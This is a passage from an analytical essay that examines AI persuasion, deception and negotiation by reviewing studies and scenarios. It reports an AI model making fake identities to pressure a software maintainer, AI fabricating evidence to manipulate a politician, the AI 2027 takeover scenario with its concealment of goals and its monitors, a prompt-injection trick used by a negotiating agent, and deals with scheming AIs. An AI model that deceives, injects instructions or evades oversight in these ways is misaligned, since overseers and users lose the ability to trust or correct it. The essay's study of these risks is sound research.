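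Other people have since played the game. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is one player's account of giving in. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage found Yudkowsky's rules lacking and wrote a new version.

The AI player can't offer real bribes, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words that release the AI doesn't count. The gatekeeper can refuse for any reason or none, so winning at all is impressive. But the rules also forbid either player to reveal what they said unless both agree, and Yudkowsky has never published his methods. He argued that secrecy stops readers from insisting that the winning argument wouldn't have worked on them. But it also means readers can't check whether a real AI could have used that argument. For example, a gatekeeper might have given in because a surprising result would make the public take the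 dangers of AI more seriously, an argument that works only in a game.

Another objection is that the gatekeepers knew they were talking to Yudkowsky, whose work on AI they had heard of, and not to a machine that might be dangerous. This could have made them more willing to let the AI out, because nothing terrible would follow, or less willing, because he could only pretend to offer the cure for cancer that a real AI might provide. We can't tell which effect was larger, so the games are weak evidence about how someone guarding an actual AI would behave.

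The later rules also give the gatekeeper an unusual amount of power. The gatekeeper has the right to release the AI and must decide alone, without consulting a friend or referring the matter to a committee. Yudkowsky suggested trying versions with several gatekeepers, or with one who was able to release the AI but not authorized to. Those versions would be closer to how a careful company might guard an AI.

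Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right. They are good evidence against the claim that a determined person can always say no, because some determined people gave in. But they can't show how often an AI would succeed, since there were few games and the players weren't a random sample.

### Faking an identity

An AI can also pretend to be someone else, and at least one model has tried. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a cybersecurity test that July in which the institute had left internet access on and switched off some safeguards. During the test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure one of the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, but the maintainer refused.

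Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 test runs, and no resulting harm. But it warned that in several cases the actions failed only because people were vigilant.

The fake accounts made it look as though several people wanted the change, when only one agent did, but they didn't improve the code. The most relevant identity check therefore shows whether different accounts belong to different people. To stop an AI from posing as a particular person, such as a finance director, staff can call back on a number they already have or require a digital signature that the AI can't produce. A rule that AIs must label themselves is of little use here, because an AI that invents a person will not add the label.

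Identity checks are harder to apply in open-source software, where strangers often contribute under made-up names. Checking the code is more useful there than checking who contributed it, as the maintainer's refusal suggests. Identity checks also fail if the AI gets a real person to act for it.

### Earning trust with good advice

An AI may not need a false identity if people have good reasons to trust it under its own name. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that it will usually be in people's interests to believe a very capable AI, which makes it unlike a salesman with a clever pitch. The danger is that people won't notice the few occasions when it lies.

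The essay imagines an AI that wants to turn a politician against a longtime adviser. The politician once ignored the AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the AI says the adviser is secretly undermining the politician. A think-tank report and a flood of emails from constituents seem to support the claim, but the AI has influenced or fabricated much of this evidence. When the politician asks for the opposing case, the AI supplies only weak arguments. The essay argues that an AI wouldn't need to be able to convince people of every possible claim, such as that 1 + 1 = 3, and it doesn't assert that an AI could.

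This argument fits the evidence on source credibility, since trusted sources changed more minds with the same articles. An AI that lies only once also avoids a difficulty Claude had in the quiz experiment, where participants became harder to mislead after rejecting one of its false claims.

The argument is weaker if people can check the advice independently. The politician could ask the adviser directly or call a few of the constituents. The essay's answer is that busy people rarely check every claim, and that those who distrust a very capable AI will fall behind those who rely on it. That seems plausible for routine decisions, but dismissing a close adviser isn't routine, and even a politician who usually trusts the AI has time to make some calls first.

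A good record is also better evidence of competence than of honesty. An AI that always tells the truth and an AI that is saving its only lie for an important occasion will have the same record until that occasion. Human advisers pose the same problem, but a human adviser has to build a reputation one client at a time. Copies of an AI model share a name, so advice from one copy can make people trust all of them.

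To detect the lie, the politician's staff could check whether the company had replaced the model since it earned its reputation, because a new model may behave differently under the same name. They could also check whether apparently separate sources of supporting evidence all trace back to the same AI. Both checks would be more useful than confirming that the politician is talking to the usual AI, which would not expose the lie because the usual AI is the one lying. The essay recommends using several AIs with conflicting goals to catch one another's lies, though it acknowledges that they might collude. It also recommends preventing copies of an AI across a government from sharing a large memory.

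### Receiving authority from an organisation

An organisation can give an AI standing before it has earned any trust. In January 2026, according to the same essay, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the AI model Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. Permission to use a network shows staff that their employer considers the AI fit for their work, though it doesn't give the AI authority over anyone. Some organisations may go further and tell staff to follow an AI's instructions.

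Suppose a hospital installs an AI to check prescriptions and tells its nurses to withhold a drug whenever the AI raises an alarm. A nurse who would ignore the same warning from an unknown chatbot now acts on it, because the hospital has made doing so part of the job and will take responsibility if the alarm is false. The AI's wording hardly affects the nurse's decision. A copy of the AI on the nurse's phone would have the same medical knowledge but no power to delay a dose.

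Verifying that the alarm came from the hospital's system would stop an impostor, but it would make nurses more likely to obey the official AI, even when its advice was harmful. So the hospital also has to check what the AI is allowed to do. The hospital could let the AI delay a dose but require a doctor's signature to change one, and keep a record of who gave the AI each permission. It could also withdraw the AI's authority at any time, although nurses who had seen a year of accurate warnings might keep following them.

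## Deception: the liar, the listener and the checks between them

Unlike a truthful persuader, who is finished once the listener agrees, a liar has to stay believed afterwards, when other people may find evidence against the story. In forecasts, an AI's "deception ability" can mean that the AI is willing to deceive, that it can construct a consistent false story, or that people will believe it. Any one of these can be true without the others.

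### Willing, skilled and believed

Willingness to lie is a disposition, not an ability, and it passes the duplicate test because two copies of a model with the same parameters are equally likely to lie when given the same input. How often they lie still depends on the task. A model that is honest with customers may lie freely when it plays a murderer in a game.

Skill at building a false story also belongs mostly to the agent. The liar has to remember what it told each person, work out what each of them already knows, and avoid contradicting itself. A duplicate of the liar could do this anywhere if it had the same information. Without that information, even a skilled liar slips up, as the isolated copies of Agent-4 do in the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*.

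Being believed depends on the listener as well as the liar, because a duplicate of the liar could tell the same story equally well and not be believed by someone who had already seen the bank statements. Trying more often doesn't guarantee success either. Google DeepMind's researchers found that a version of their model that tried to manipulate people more often did not influence more of them.

Deception doesn't require a false statement. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's *Among Us* (2025) counts any statement or action as deceptive if it is meant to mislead for advantage, so a true statement that changes the subject can qualify.

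### Believable speakers

People are poor at catching lies just by watching and listening. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 24,483 people who had judged speakers in real time without special training. They were right 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies.

Bond and DePaulo's second meta-analysis (2008) measured how much individuals differ, using 247 samples. After they corrected for luck, the standard deviation in the share of lies that people caught was less than one percentage point. The best judges did no better than the luckiest would have if everyone had guessed. Speakers differed far more in how honest they seemed, whether or not they were telling the truth, and this affected the verdict more than any other difference between individuals. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* (2018)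 replicated the pattern, even with listeners who didn't know the speaker's language.

The communication researcher Timothy Levine reports that virtually everyone tends to believe certain people, across audiences and even cultures. In the social relations model, with the speaker as actor and the listener as partner, this is a large actor effect. Levine has identified eleven signs, such as confidence and a friendly manner, that together make a person seem sincere.

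Believability depends on the listener as well as the speaker. It looks like a trait of the speaker because most listeners take the same things as signs of honesty, so a speaker who shows those signs does well with nearly all of them. Even a perfect copy of the most sincere speaker would have no advantage with an accountant who sees only the receipts.

It is also unclear how much of the difference, if any, comes from speakers. Many studies can't distinguish a good liar from a good lie, because they don't separate speakers from their messages. Volz, Reinhard and Müller (2023), in *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?*, used several messages from each speaker and more than 45,000 judgments. How easy it was to judge a message correctly varied between messages but not between speakers. Whether a listener called a message true depended mainly on how trusting that listener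 was. This is compatible with Levine's view of accuracy, since a person who always looks honest is judged correctly when truthful and wrongly when lying, and these effects cancel out. It fits less well with the claim that the speaker matters most to whether people believe a message.

Training people to look for better signs might not help much. In *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) concluded that people miss lies mainly because good signs barely exist, rather than because they rely on the wrong ones. An AI that writes text offers even fewer signs. It has no voice to tremble, and it can easily add convincing detail, which makes detail a less reliable sign of honesty than it is in humans. An AI may start out as believable as the most sincere-looking humans, but it would lose some of that advantage if people stopped treating fluent, confident writing as a sign of honesty.

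### Believing by default

Levine's truth-default theory explains why people miss so many lies. In his IAI essay *When to believe lies*, Levine says that people believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion, and that they usually don't even think about whether the other person is being honest. This is sensible, because most people are honest unless they have a reason not to be.

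People usually discover lies through evidence or a confession rather than the liar's manner. When Levine and several colleagues asked college students in 2002 how they had discovered a lie, most described information from a third person, physical evidence, a conflict with something they already knew, or a confession. Students could report only lies they had discovered, so the study can't show how many went undetected. But it suggests that other people and records are more likely to expose a liar than a listener watching for nervousness.

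Not everyone accepts the default. Street argues that listeners make informed guesses from the context when the speaker gives them little to go on. ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016), in *Can Ordinary People Detect Deception After All?*, argue that people detect lies better when the stakes are high or when they worry less about the consequences of accusing someone. On all these accounts, the same lie may be caught in one setting and missed in another. A clerk who would lose a promotion for accusing the company's AI of lying is a worse safeguard than an outside auditor who is equally good at spotting lies.

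### Deception ratings from games

Most of the recent evidence about AI deception comes from games with hidden roles. In Among Us, most players are crewmates, who complete tasks around a spaceship, and a few are impostors, who secretly kill crewmates. When someone finds a body, the survivors hold a meeting and vote on whom to eject. Impostors win if they equal the crewmates in number or, in some versions, if time runs out.

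Golechha and Garriga-Alonso gave eleven models a "Deception Elo" from 810 such games, adapting the rating system used in chess. Every model starts at 1,500. An impostor with rating *R*, facing crewmates with an average rating of *C*, has this expected chance of winning:

> 1 / (1 + 10^((*C* − *R*)/400))

A model's rating goes up after a win and down after a loss, and changes more if the result was unexpected. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 had much higher ratings than smaller models as impostors but were no better as crewmates. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso concluded that the frontier models were winning because they were better at deceiving other players, rather than at detecting deception.

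They call the rating an unbounded measure of deceptive capability. The rating scale has no upper limit, but that is no evidence that the capability has none, because the chance of winning can't exceed 100%. An impostor rated 400 points above the crew should win 91% of the time, and one rated 800 points above should win 99%. The game can also set a lower limit. If a crewmate happens to see the murder in 40% of games and nothing the impostor says can help, even a perfect liar wins only 60% of games, and its rating against crewmates rated 1,500 settles at about 1,570.

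The winners also may not have won by deceiving anybody. Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 8,718 games with 21 models and asked the players before and after each discussion how likely each of the others was to be an impostor. A successful deceiver should leave a discussion under less suspicion, but when the models played against copies of themselves, all 21 left under more suspicion on average. When different models played each other, a model's rating as a crewmate correlated strongly with its skill at spotting impostors (0.81), but its rating as an impostor correlated only weakly with how well it lowered suspicion (0.22, which could be chance). Impostors won mainly by killing efficiently and staying alive.

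This measure can underrate a liar's skill, because meetings bring out true evidence as well as lies. Suspicion of a guilty player may rise during a meeting even if it would have risen more without the player's lies. A fairer comparison would be with meetings in which the impostor kept silent. Still, Mirakhor's results show that a rating computed from wins can't establish that a model is good at being believed.

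The set-up affected who won more than the model did. When models played their own copies, crewmates won over 92% of games against one impostor, but only 46% when four crewmates faced two impostors. Mirakhor also had 37 pairs of models play each other and then swap roles, and in 26 pairs the crewmates won whichever model played them. The rules of discussion also had a large effect. Players had to report what they had seen before anyone could make an accusation, then answer questions, then declare how they would vote. Without this procedure, crewmates' votes were 21.6 percentage points less accurate, although the impostors were no better at lying.

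### Do the ratings transfer?

Results can differ even between versions of the same game. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found that stronger models gained more at deception than at detection, while Mirakhor found the reverse. Crewmates won 74% of Mirakhor's games between copies of the same model, but *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) reports that impostors won most of 1,100 games played with Llama 3.2. The studies used different models, group sizes and rules, and the results of any one would have been a poor guide to the others.

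Mirakhor's models were also worse at lowering suspicion when they faced a different model instead of their own copies. The drop was largest for the models that had done best against their copies. Some of that drop may be regression to the mean, as with the star analysts, but a model's lies may also work best on listeners that reason as it does.

Some skill seems to carry over between roles. *Game Arena* (2026) separated each model's contribution from the advantage of its role across 31,472 games of Werewolf, in which villagers try to identify the werewolves among them. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did well both as werewolves and as villagers, while GPT-5 mini did badly at everything. A model that follows the game better probably plays every part of it better, which is a reason to expect some transfer to similar games.

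It is harder to establish whether models can also deceive people. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) points out that ratings from games between models only rank the models against one another. Models may also be easy to fool. *WOLF* (2025) describes an earlier game, The Traitors, in which models lied but easily fell for other players' lies. A few games have mixed models and people. In one, described in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a system built on GPT-4 played Werewolf with humans and won as often in the deceptive role as they did. But players took turns to type, which may have suited the AI better than ordinary conversation would, and here too, winning doesn't show that the other players believed it. The quiz experiment with Claude is more direct evidence that people accept an AI's false claims, though the claims were about trivia, not the AI's own conduct.

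The games may both understate and overstate how well an AI could deceive people inside a company. Players know that somebody is lying, so they don't believe one another by default, and the ratings may understate how easily an AI could mislead people who suspect nothing. But players also can't request server logs, call a witness or produce an invoice six months later, so the ratings may overstate how well a lie would hold up where people can check it. Text-only games also leave out most of what makes humans believable to one another, which is why *Lies We Can See* (2026) moved Among Us into a three-dimensional world where players can watch what others do. A high rating is therefore a reason to test a model on the audience in question, but it can't replace that test.

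### A hundred checks

Takeover forecasts usually depend on a lie going undiscovered for a long time, but even a small chance of discovery adds up over repeated checks. If each of *n* independent checks has a chance *p* of exposing the lie, the probability that none of them does is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The percentages below are invented for illustration.

| | Survives 100 checks | Survives 200 checks |
|---|---|---|
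| 2% chance of detection per check | 13% | 2% |
| 1% chance of detection per check | 37% | 13% |
| 2% per check, with a 10% chance of a blind spot that all the checks share | 22% | 12% |

If a liar cuts the chance of being caught at each check from 2% to 1%, the chance of surviving 100 checks nearly triples, from 13% to 37%. If the institution then doubles the number of checks, the chance of surviving them all falls back to 13%, and the liar has to halve the risk per check again to restore it. Which side wins depends on whether it takes less effort to improve the lie or to add checks.

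The last row shows the effect of checks that aren't independent. Suppose all of them are AI monitors built on the same model, and there is a 10% chance that the lie is of a kind this model can't recognise. The lie then survives with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.98^*n*, which never falls below 10% however many monitors the institution adds. Adding one outside auditor with a 50% chance of catching any lie would cut the figure for 100 monitors from 22% to 11%, slightly more than adding another 100 monitors would. At the extreme, if 100 monitors always reach the same verdict, they are equivalent to one check, and the lie survives 98% of the time. The checks on Agent-5 in *AI 2027* are closer to this extreme than to the first row, since Agent-5 largely designed them.

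The formula also assumes that detecting a lie ends it. In practice, checks raise false alarms, and someone has to decide which alarms to act on. The listeners in Bond and DePaulo's studies took 39% of truths for lies, so if a hundred of them judged an honest person, at least one would almost certainly accuse that person too. If a hundred checks were each wrong about only 1% of honest statements, 63% of honest statements would still set off at least one alarm. Staff who can't investigate all of these alarms will start to ignore them. Even a correct alarm achieves little unless people act on it together. In Mirakhor's games, crewmates' success was related as closely to whether they voted together (0.83) as to whether they could tell who was guilty.

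### Lies that nobody can check

A defender of the forecast can reply that a very capable AI would avoid lies that face a hundred checks and choose ones that nobody can test, such as a false account of its own intentions, a prediction about next year, or a technical claim that no human can follow. This is a good reply, because choosing which lie to tell is a skill that a duplicate of the AI would share.

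But claims that can't be checked may also achieve less. In Milkowski and Weninger's games, 91% of the impostors' deceptive statements were vague or noncommittal and only 2% were outright falsehoods. Vagueness increased as the group ejected more players, but it didn't improve the impostors' chances of winning. Llama 3.2 is a weak model by current standards and may have been vague because it had nothing better to say. Even so, an impostor that says "I was near Storage earlier" gives the others nothing to disprove, but also no reason to clear it.

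How often a takeover plan can make do with uncheckable lies is something one can test on a particular plan. The AIs in *AI 2027* have to hide at least five things:

- Their real goals. No outside record could reveal these, so people would have to examine the models themselves.
- The forged tool for reading models' thoughts. An outside laboratory could expose it by testing it.
- The fact that Agent-4 designed its successor to protect its own interests. Only experts could discover this, and perhaps not even they could.
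- The secrets that copies pass to one another. Investigators could expose these by questioning the copies separately.
- The warnings that the committee doesn't get to see. Any member of staff who knows of them could pass them on.

By this count, only the first can't be checked with ordinary evidence, though the people available may be unable to check the third. The other three survive because nobody with the power to check them does so, and that depends on OpenBrain and its committee. An AI with a different plan might do better. If it did nothing suspicious for years, it would need to lie only about its goals. But it would gain nothing from the lie until it acted, and actions such as moving money or taking over computers tend to leave records.

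If exposing one lie exposes the whole plan, the plan is no more likely to stay secret than its most exposed lie. For example, if a plan needs ten lies, and nine can't be checked but the tenth faces 100 independent checks that each have a 2% chance of catching it, the plan has about a 13% chance of staying secret, and improving the other nine lies doesn't change that.

Timing would change this. The tenth lie needs to last only until exposure no longer matters, and an AI might put off every checkable act until just before then. With five checks left instead of a hundred, the same lie goes undetected 90% of the time. A forecaster whose prediction relies on deception should therefore say how many checks lie between the first discoverable act and the point when discovery would come too late to help.

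## Negotiation: skill, outside options and the power to make commitments

An AI that wants something from people can offer them something in return instead of deceiving them. Forecasters who expect superhuman negotiation usually mean that an AI would get much better terms than a person could. How much better depends on what each side would do without a deal and whether each can trust the other to keep one.

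### The range of possible deals

Suppose a seller will take no less than 60 for a machine and a buyer will pay up to 100. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal, and they have a gain of 40 to divide. A seller who wins half the gain gets 80, and one who wins 90% of it gets 96. If the buyer then finds another seller offering the same machine at 70, even a perfect negotiator can get no more than 70, which is less than the seller who won half the gain got before. Skill moves the price within a range set by the two walk-away values, which are what each side gets without a deal.

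In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for where two equally skilled bargainers would settle. Let *u* be what each side gets from a deal and *d* its walk-away value, with *S* for the seller and *B* for the buyer. They choose the deal that maximises

> (*u*_S − *d*_S) × (*u*_B − *d*_B)

At a price of *p*, the seller gains *p* − 60 and the buyer gains 100 − *p*, and the product of these gains is largest when *p* is 80. Once the second seller appears, the buyer can gain 30 by buying elsewhere, so the product becomes (*p* − 60) × (70 − *p*) and the price falls to 65.

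Economists allow for unequal bargainers by raising the seller's gain to the power α and the buyer's to the power 1 − α, where α is between 0 and 1. The price is then 60 + 40α when there is no second seller and 60 + 10α when there is one. A seller whose α rises from 0.5 to 0.9 earns 16 more in the first case and only 4 more in the second.

### Patience

The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 that α can reflect patience instead of skill. In his model, the two sides take turns to make offers, and a deal loses some of its value with each round of delay. The seller keeps a fraction δ_S of the value per round and the buyer keeps δ_B. Each side accepts an offer if it is worth at least as much as waiting to make the next one. If the seller goes first, the seller's share of the gain is

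> (1 − δ_B) / (1 − δ_B × δ_S)

If both sides keep 90% of the value after each round of delay, the seller gets 53% of the gain and the price is about 81. If the buyer keeps only 60% while the seller still keeps 90%, the seller gets 87% and the price is about 95. Both bargainers are perfectly rational, so neither has outwitted the other. The model also treats alternatives differently from Nash's rule. In the first case, an offer of 70 from a rival seller would bring the price down to about 70, but one of 85 would change nothing, because the buyer already pays less than that.

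Some people are patient by temperament, but much patience comes from the situation. An exact copy of a patient seller would have to hurry if its rent were due on Friday. An AI whose developer plans to replace it next month is also short of time, however intelligent it is.

### The power to bind oneself

Thomas Schelling argued in "An Essay on Bargaining" (1956) that a negotiator can gain more by giving up options than by arguing well. Suppose the buyer signs a contract with a third party, promising to forfeit 50 if they pay more than 62 for the machine. Paying 80 would then cost the buyer 130 in total, more than the machine is worth to them, so the seller has to choose between selling for 62 and not selling.

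Weakness can have the same effect. If an employer has forbidden its negotiator to go above 62, the seller can't talk that negotiator into 63. There is no point in threatening someone who can't receive the threat. Cleverness can even be a handicap, because the other side may believe a stubborn negotiator's commitment but expect a clever one to find a way out of it.

The buyer's contract works only if the seller hears about it in time and believes that the third party would collect. The seller can ignore the contract if no court would enforce the forfeit, or if the third party would cancel it for a small fee. A copy of the buyer in a country without reliable courts could sign the same contract and gain nothing.

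Promises, like threats, need something to make them credible. Schelling pointed out that a corporation benefits from being open to lawsuits, because people can then rely on its promises. For example, few banks would lend to a firm they couldn't take to court.

### People who bargain well with different partners

Within the range, some people get consistently better results. In a 2008 study, *Are Some Negotiators Better Than Others?*, Hillary Anger Elfenbein and colleagues had people negotiate with several partners each and analysed the results with the social relations model. Individual differences accounted for 46% of the variation in how much people gained, which is good evidence of an actor effect. Intelligence explained little of this variation. According to the Program on Negotiation's *Conflict Management and Negotiation*, the most intelligent people in the study created more value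 for both sides combined but claimed slightly less for themselves.

Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein combined the available studies in *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence* and found that all three traits help to predict negotiation results. Researchers had long believed that individual differences matter little in negotiation.

Results also depend on who is paired with whom. In *On the relative importance of individual-level characteristics and dyadic interaction effects*, Elfenbein, Eisenkraft and colleagues came about as close to a duplicate test as anyone can with humans. They had twins bargain with a series of counterparts while their co-twins bargained separately with the counterparts' co-twins. The pairing explained more of the variation in economic results than individual differences did. Individual skill may show up more clearly when negotiators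 can also discover ways to create value, as in the 2008 exercise, than when they only divide a fixed amount, as in this experiment.

### A tournament of agents

AI agents can negotiate with far more partners than any human participant can. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) invited people to write instructions for a negotiating agent, then paired every agent with every other to negotiate a rental contract, a job offer and the price of a chair. The tournament included more than 180,000 negotiations. All the agents used the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so differences in their results came from their instructions.

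Agents instructed to be warm and friendly reached more deals but got less from each one than dominant agents did. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal" that was told to use ruthless tactics and did badly because its opponents kept walking away.

Ruthlessness might have helped if the opponents had had more to lose by leaving. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, since that side may keep negotiating even if the other treats it badly. The best style therefore depends partly on how good the opponent's alternatives are.

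One of the agents that claimed the most value used a trick whose success depends on the opponent. It sent opponents a message that looked like a system instruction, telling them to list their offers from opening to final and assuring them that the agent wouldn't see the answers. Many language models follow such instructions, but a human negotiator would probably recognise the trick.

### When a stronger model meets a weaker one

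Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) varied the model while keeping the people and goods the same. In December 2025, Claude agents bought and sold the personal belongings of 69 Anthropic employees, each with $100 to spend. The company ran the same market four times. In the run that counted, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, and they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of the other runs, each employee had a 50% chance of getting a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

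For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, against an average price of about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was. People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice, since they rated their deals just as fair as everyone else did. Stanford HAI's *The art of the automated negotiation* reports a smaller gap in simulated retail sales, where buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more.

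An advantage of 12 or 13% of the price is a clear actor effect, and it would add up over thousands of sales. But the owner could have kept the bicycle, and the buyer could have bought another, which limited what any agent could get.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over wholesale contracts, using nine models from three companies. Neither side got anything without a deal. Within one company's range, the stronger model did better in both roles. A GPT-5-mini buyer got 35% of the gain from the deal against a GPT-5.2 seller, and a GPT-5.2 buyer got 52% against a GPT-5-mini seller. The table shows the buyer's share when the three companies' leading models negotiated with one another and with copies of themselves.

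| Seller | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini 3 Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 54% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43% | 54% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66% | 79% | 91% |

Liang and Xu call a model's bargaining advantage "relational, not intrinsic", because a model's share changes with its opponent. But actor and partner effects come close to simply adding. One number for each buyer and one for each seller, added together, reproduce all nine results in the table to within three percentage points, so the particular pairing matters little beyond that. A single score for negotiation would still mislead, because Qwen3-Max is the best buyer against every seller and the worst seller to every buyer. Three models are too few to tell whether this difference between roles is common.

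Patience mattered more than the choice of model. The researchers told both agents how much each round of delay would reduce each side's payoff. When leading models from different companies met, the buyer got 81% of the gain if delay reduced the buyer's payoff a little and the seller's a lot, and 46% in the reverse case. With fully rational bargainers, the buyer's shares would have been about 91% and 13%. The design of the main experiment explained only about 15% of the variation in shares. Patience accounted for 90% of that explained variation, and capability for 8%.

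Capability did more to prevent mistakes. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, and the strongest group never did.

The agents' patience was a number in their prompts, so a company could order its agent to wait longer than the company itself would like. This is a version of Schelling's negotiator with strict orders. The tactic works only if the other side knows about the orders and believes them, which the researchers ensured by telling both agents.

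*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports that buyers got worse results when facing a monopoly, and that no model tested bargained well enough to avoid this.

### The cost of an AI label

An AI may also get worse terms just because people know it is an AI. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had 2,234 people bargain in groups of three. In each round a group had 12 points to divide, and any two players could agree on a split and leave out the third. Every player was human, but the screen labelled some of them as AI to the others, and players couldn't see their own labels.

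In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less per round. Other players left them out of slightly more deals, but most of the loss came from worse terms in the deals they joined. The loss was about the same when the instructions described the AI as acting for a human. Since players with and without the AI label had the same abilities on average, the difference must come from how others saw them. A real AI might bargain well enough to make up for this disadvantage.

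### Deals with an AI that can't sign a contract

The agents in *Project Deal* could make promises because their owners brought the goods afterwards. An AI acting for itself has no owner to do this. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* points out that AIs are not legal persons and so can't rely on courts to enforce a contract. Nobody can sue them either, so people have little reason to rely on their promises.

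The essay is about schemers, AIs that secretly work towards goals their developers don't share. It focuses on early ones, which have at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future and expect more capable models to replace them. Such an AI can expect little without a deal, so both it and the company might be better off if the company paid it to admit sabotage or reveal security flaws.

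The main obstacle to a deal is trust. Suppose the AI would help in return for a guaranteed payment worth at least 10 to it, and its help is worth 40 to the company. Any payment from 10 to 40 would suit both. But if the AI thinks there is only a one-in-five chance that the company will pay, it needs a promise of at least 50, which is more than its help is worth to the company, so no deal suits both. Bargaining more skillfully wouldn't make the company more trustworthy. Companies also control what their models see and remember, and researchers often test models with invented situations, so an AI has good reason to suspect that an offer is a trick.

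Several proposals aim to make the promises believable:

- Redwood Research suggests a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. The company would donate to it, and the foundation would hold most of the money until people could judge whether the AI had kept its side. The AI would then have to trust the foundation more than the company.
- Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* is meant to help models trust a company's honest offers. One version of the idea, according to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, would mark real offers with a credible "honest" tag and compensate AIs that researchers had deceived in safety tests.
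- The law professor Peter Salib wants AIs to have rights to own property and make contracts. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research told Transformer that such rights would make deals easier to enforce but aren't strictly necessary.

If one of these raised the AI's confidence in payment from one in five to nine in ten, the smallest promise it could accept in the example would fall from 50 to about 11. The drop would come from the AI's changed position, since the model would be the same.

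The AI's own promises are harder to make believable. A company can check a reported security flaw within days, but it can't easily check a promise never to attempt a takeover. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* therefore favours deals that both sides can complete and verify soon. It adds that the people negotiating may lack the authority to offer what the AI wants, since no company can commit future generations to sharing their resources.

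There is little evidence on whether payment would change an AI's behaviour. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks instead of lying to the two of them, with donations of up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Transformer reports that Claude accepted over 75% of the time and that the researchers paid. But the money had no more effect than an offer to take its objections to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare.

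Salib argues that AIs without a cooperative option are left with only uncooperative ones, so better commitments could make a takeover attempt less likely. Better commitments could also help an AI make deals with people who would assist it against its developer. Deals with the developer become less useful as AIs improve, because a better chance of taking over raises what an AI can expect to get without a deal. Redwood Research accepts that a powerful AI might demand a substantial share of control over the future, or ignore the offer.

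### Trades that nobody saw

Walk-away values thus depend partly on ability, which helps answer the claim that skill only moves the price within a fixed range. An able negotiator also creates alternatives and finds trades nobody had noticed. Suppose the seller discovers that the buyer would pay 30 more to have the machine this week, and that fast delivery costs only 5. The range of acceptable prices now runs from 65 to 130, and an even split gives each side a gain of 32.5 instead of 20. The buyer would resist a demand for a larger share but has no reason to resist this.

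AI is already good at this kind of bargaining. *PieArena language agents negotiating against Yale MBAs* presents agents that outperform trained business students. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played trading games in groups of three, with an AI as their adviser, coach or delegate. In all three roles, the AI's proposals created more joint gain than the people's own. But the groups' total gains rose significantly only when the AI was a delegate and could act for them, because people often changed or ignored its advice in the other roles. Only 19% of the participants preferred the delegate.

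Models are also getting better at handling alternatives. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that models of the time made extreme opening offers whether their alternatives were strong or weak. In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), the average score fell from 36.4 to 30.7 when extra buyers or sellers joined, but GPT-5.4 lost only 1.6 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 0.7.

How much a better negotiator can widen the range depends on how many good trades others have missed. In Liang and Xu's simple game, the strongest models already captured 98.9% of the possible gain, so greater skill could add almost nothing. A treaty covering trade, weapons and energy probably contains many more missed trades, and an AI that could advise both governments might find terms that no diplomat would. Finding new alternatives also depends on other people. The seller of the machine could get at least 95 by finding a second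 buyer willing to pay that much, but skill can't find one if nobody else wants the machine.

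## Leadership: followers, office and organisation

A negotiator can succeed with a single agreement, but a leader needs a group of people to keep cooperating, often on matters that no agreement covers. Psychologists have disagreed since the 1940s about how much of leadership is a skill, though some forecasts treat it as another skill that AI will eventually have in abundance.

### Traits and situations

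Trait theories are attempts to identify qualities that would make someone a leader anywhere. Situational theories hold that the same qualities succeed in one group and fail in another.

Most early leadership researchers looked for traits that set leaders apart. In 1948, the psychologist Ralph Stogdill reviewed more than 124 of their studies. According to *Research on Leadership Traits*, he found that leaders differed from other group members in intelligence, persistence, self-confidence and sociability, among other traits. But no trait was associated with leadership in every kind of group. Even the most promising ones, such as intelligence, reliably distinguished leaders from followers only about 35% of the time. Many researchers gave up on traits, and according to Zaccaro (2007), most major textbooks also rejected trait explanations for the next 30 to 40 years.

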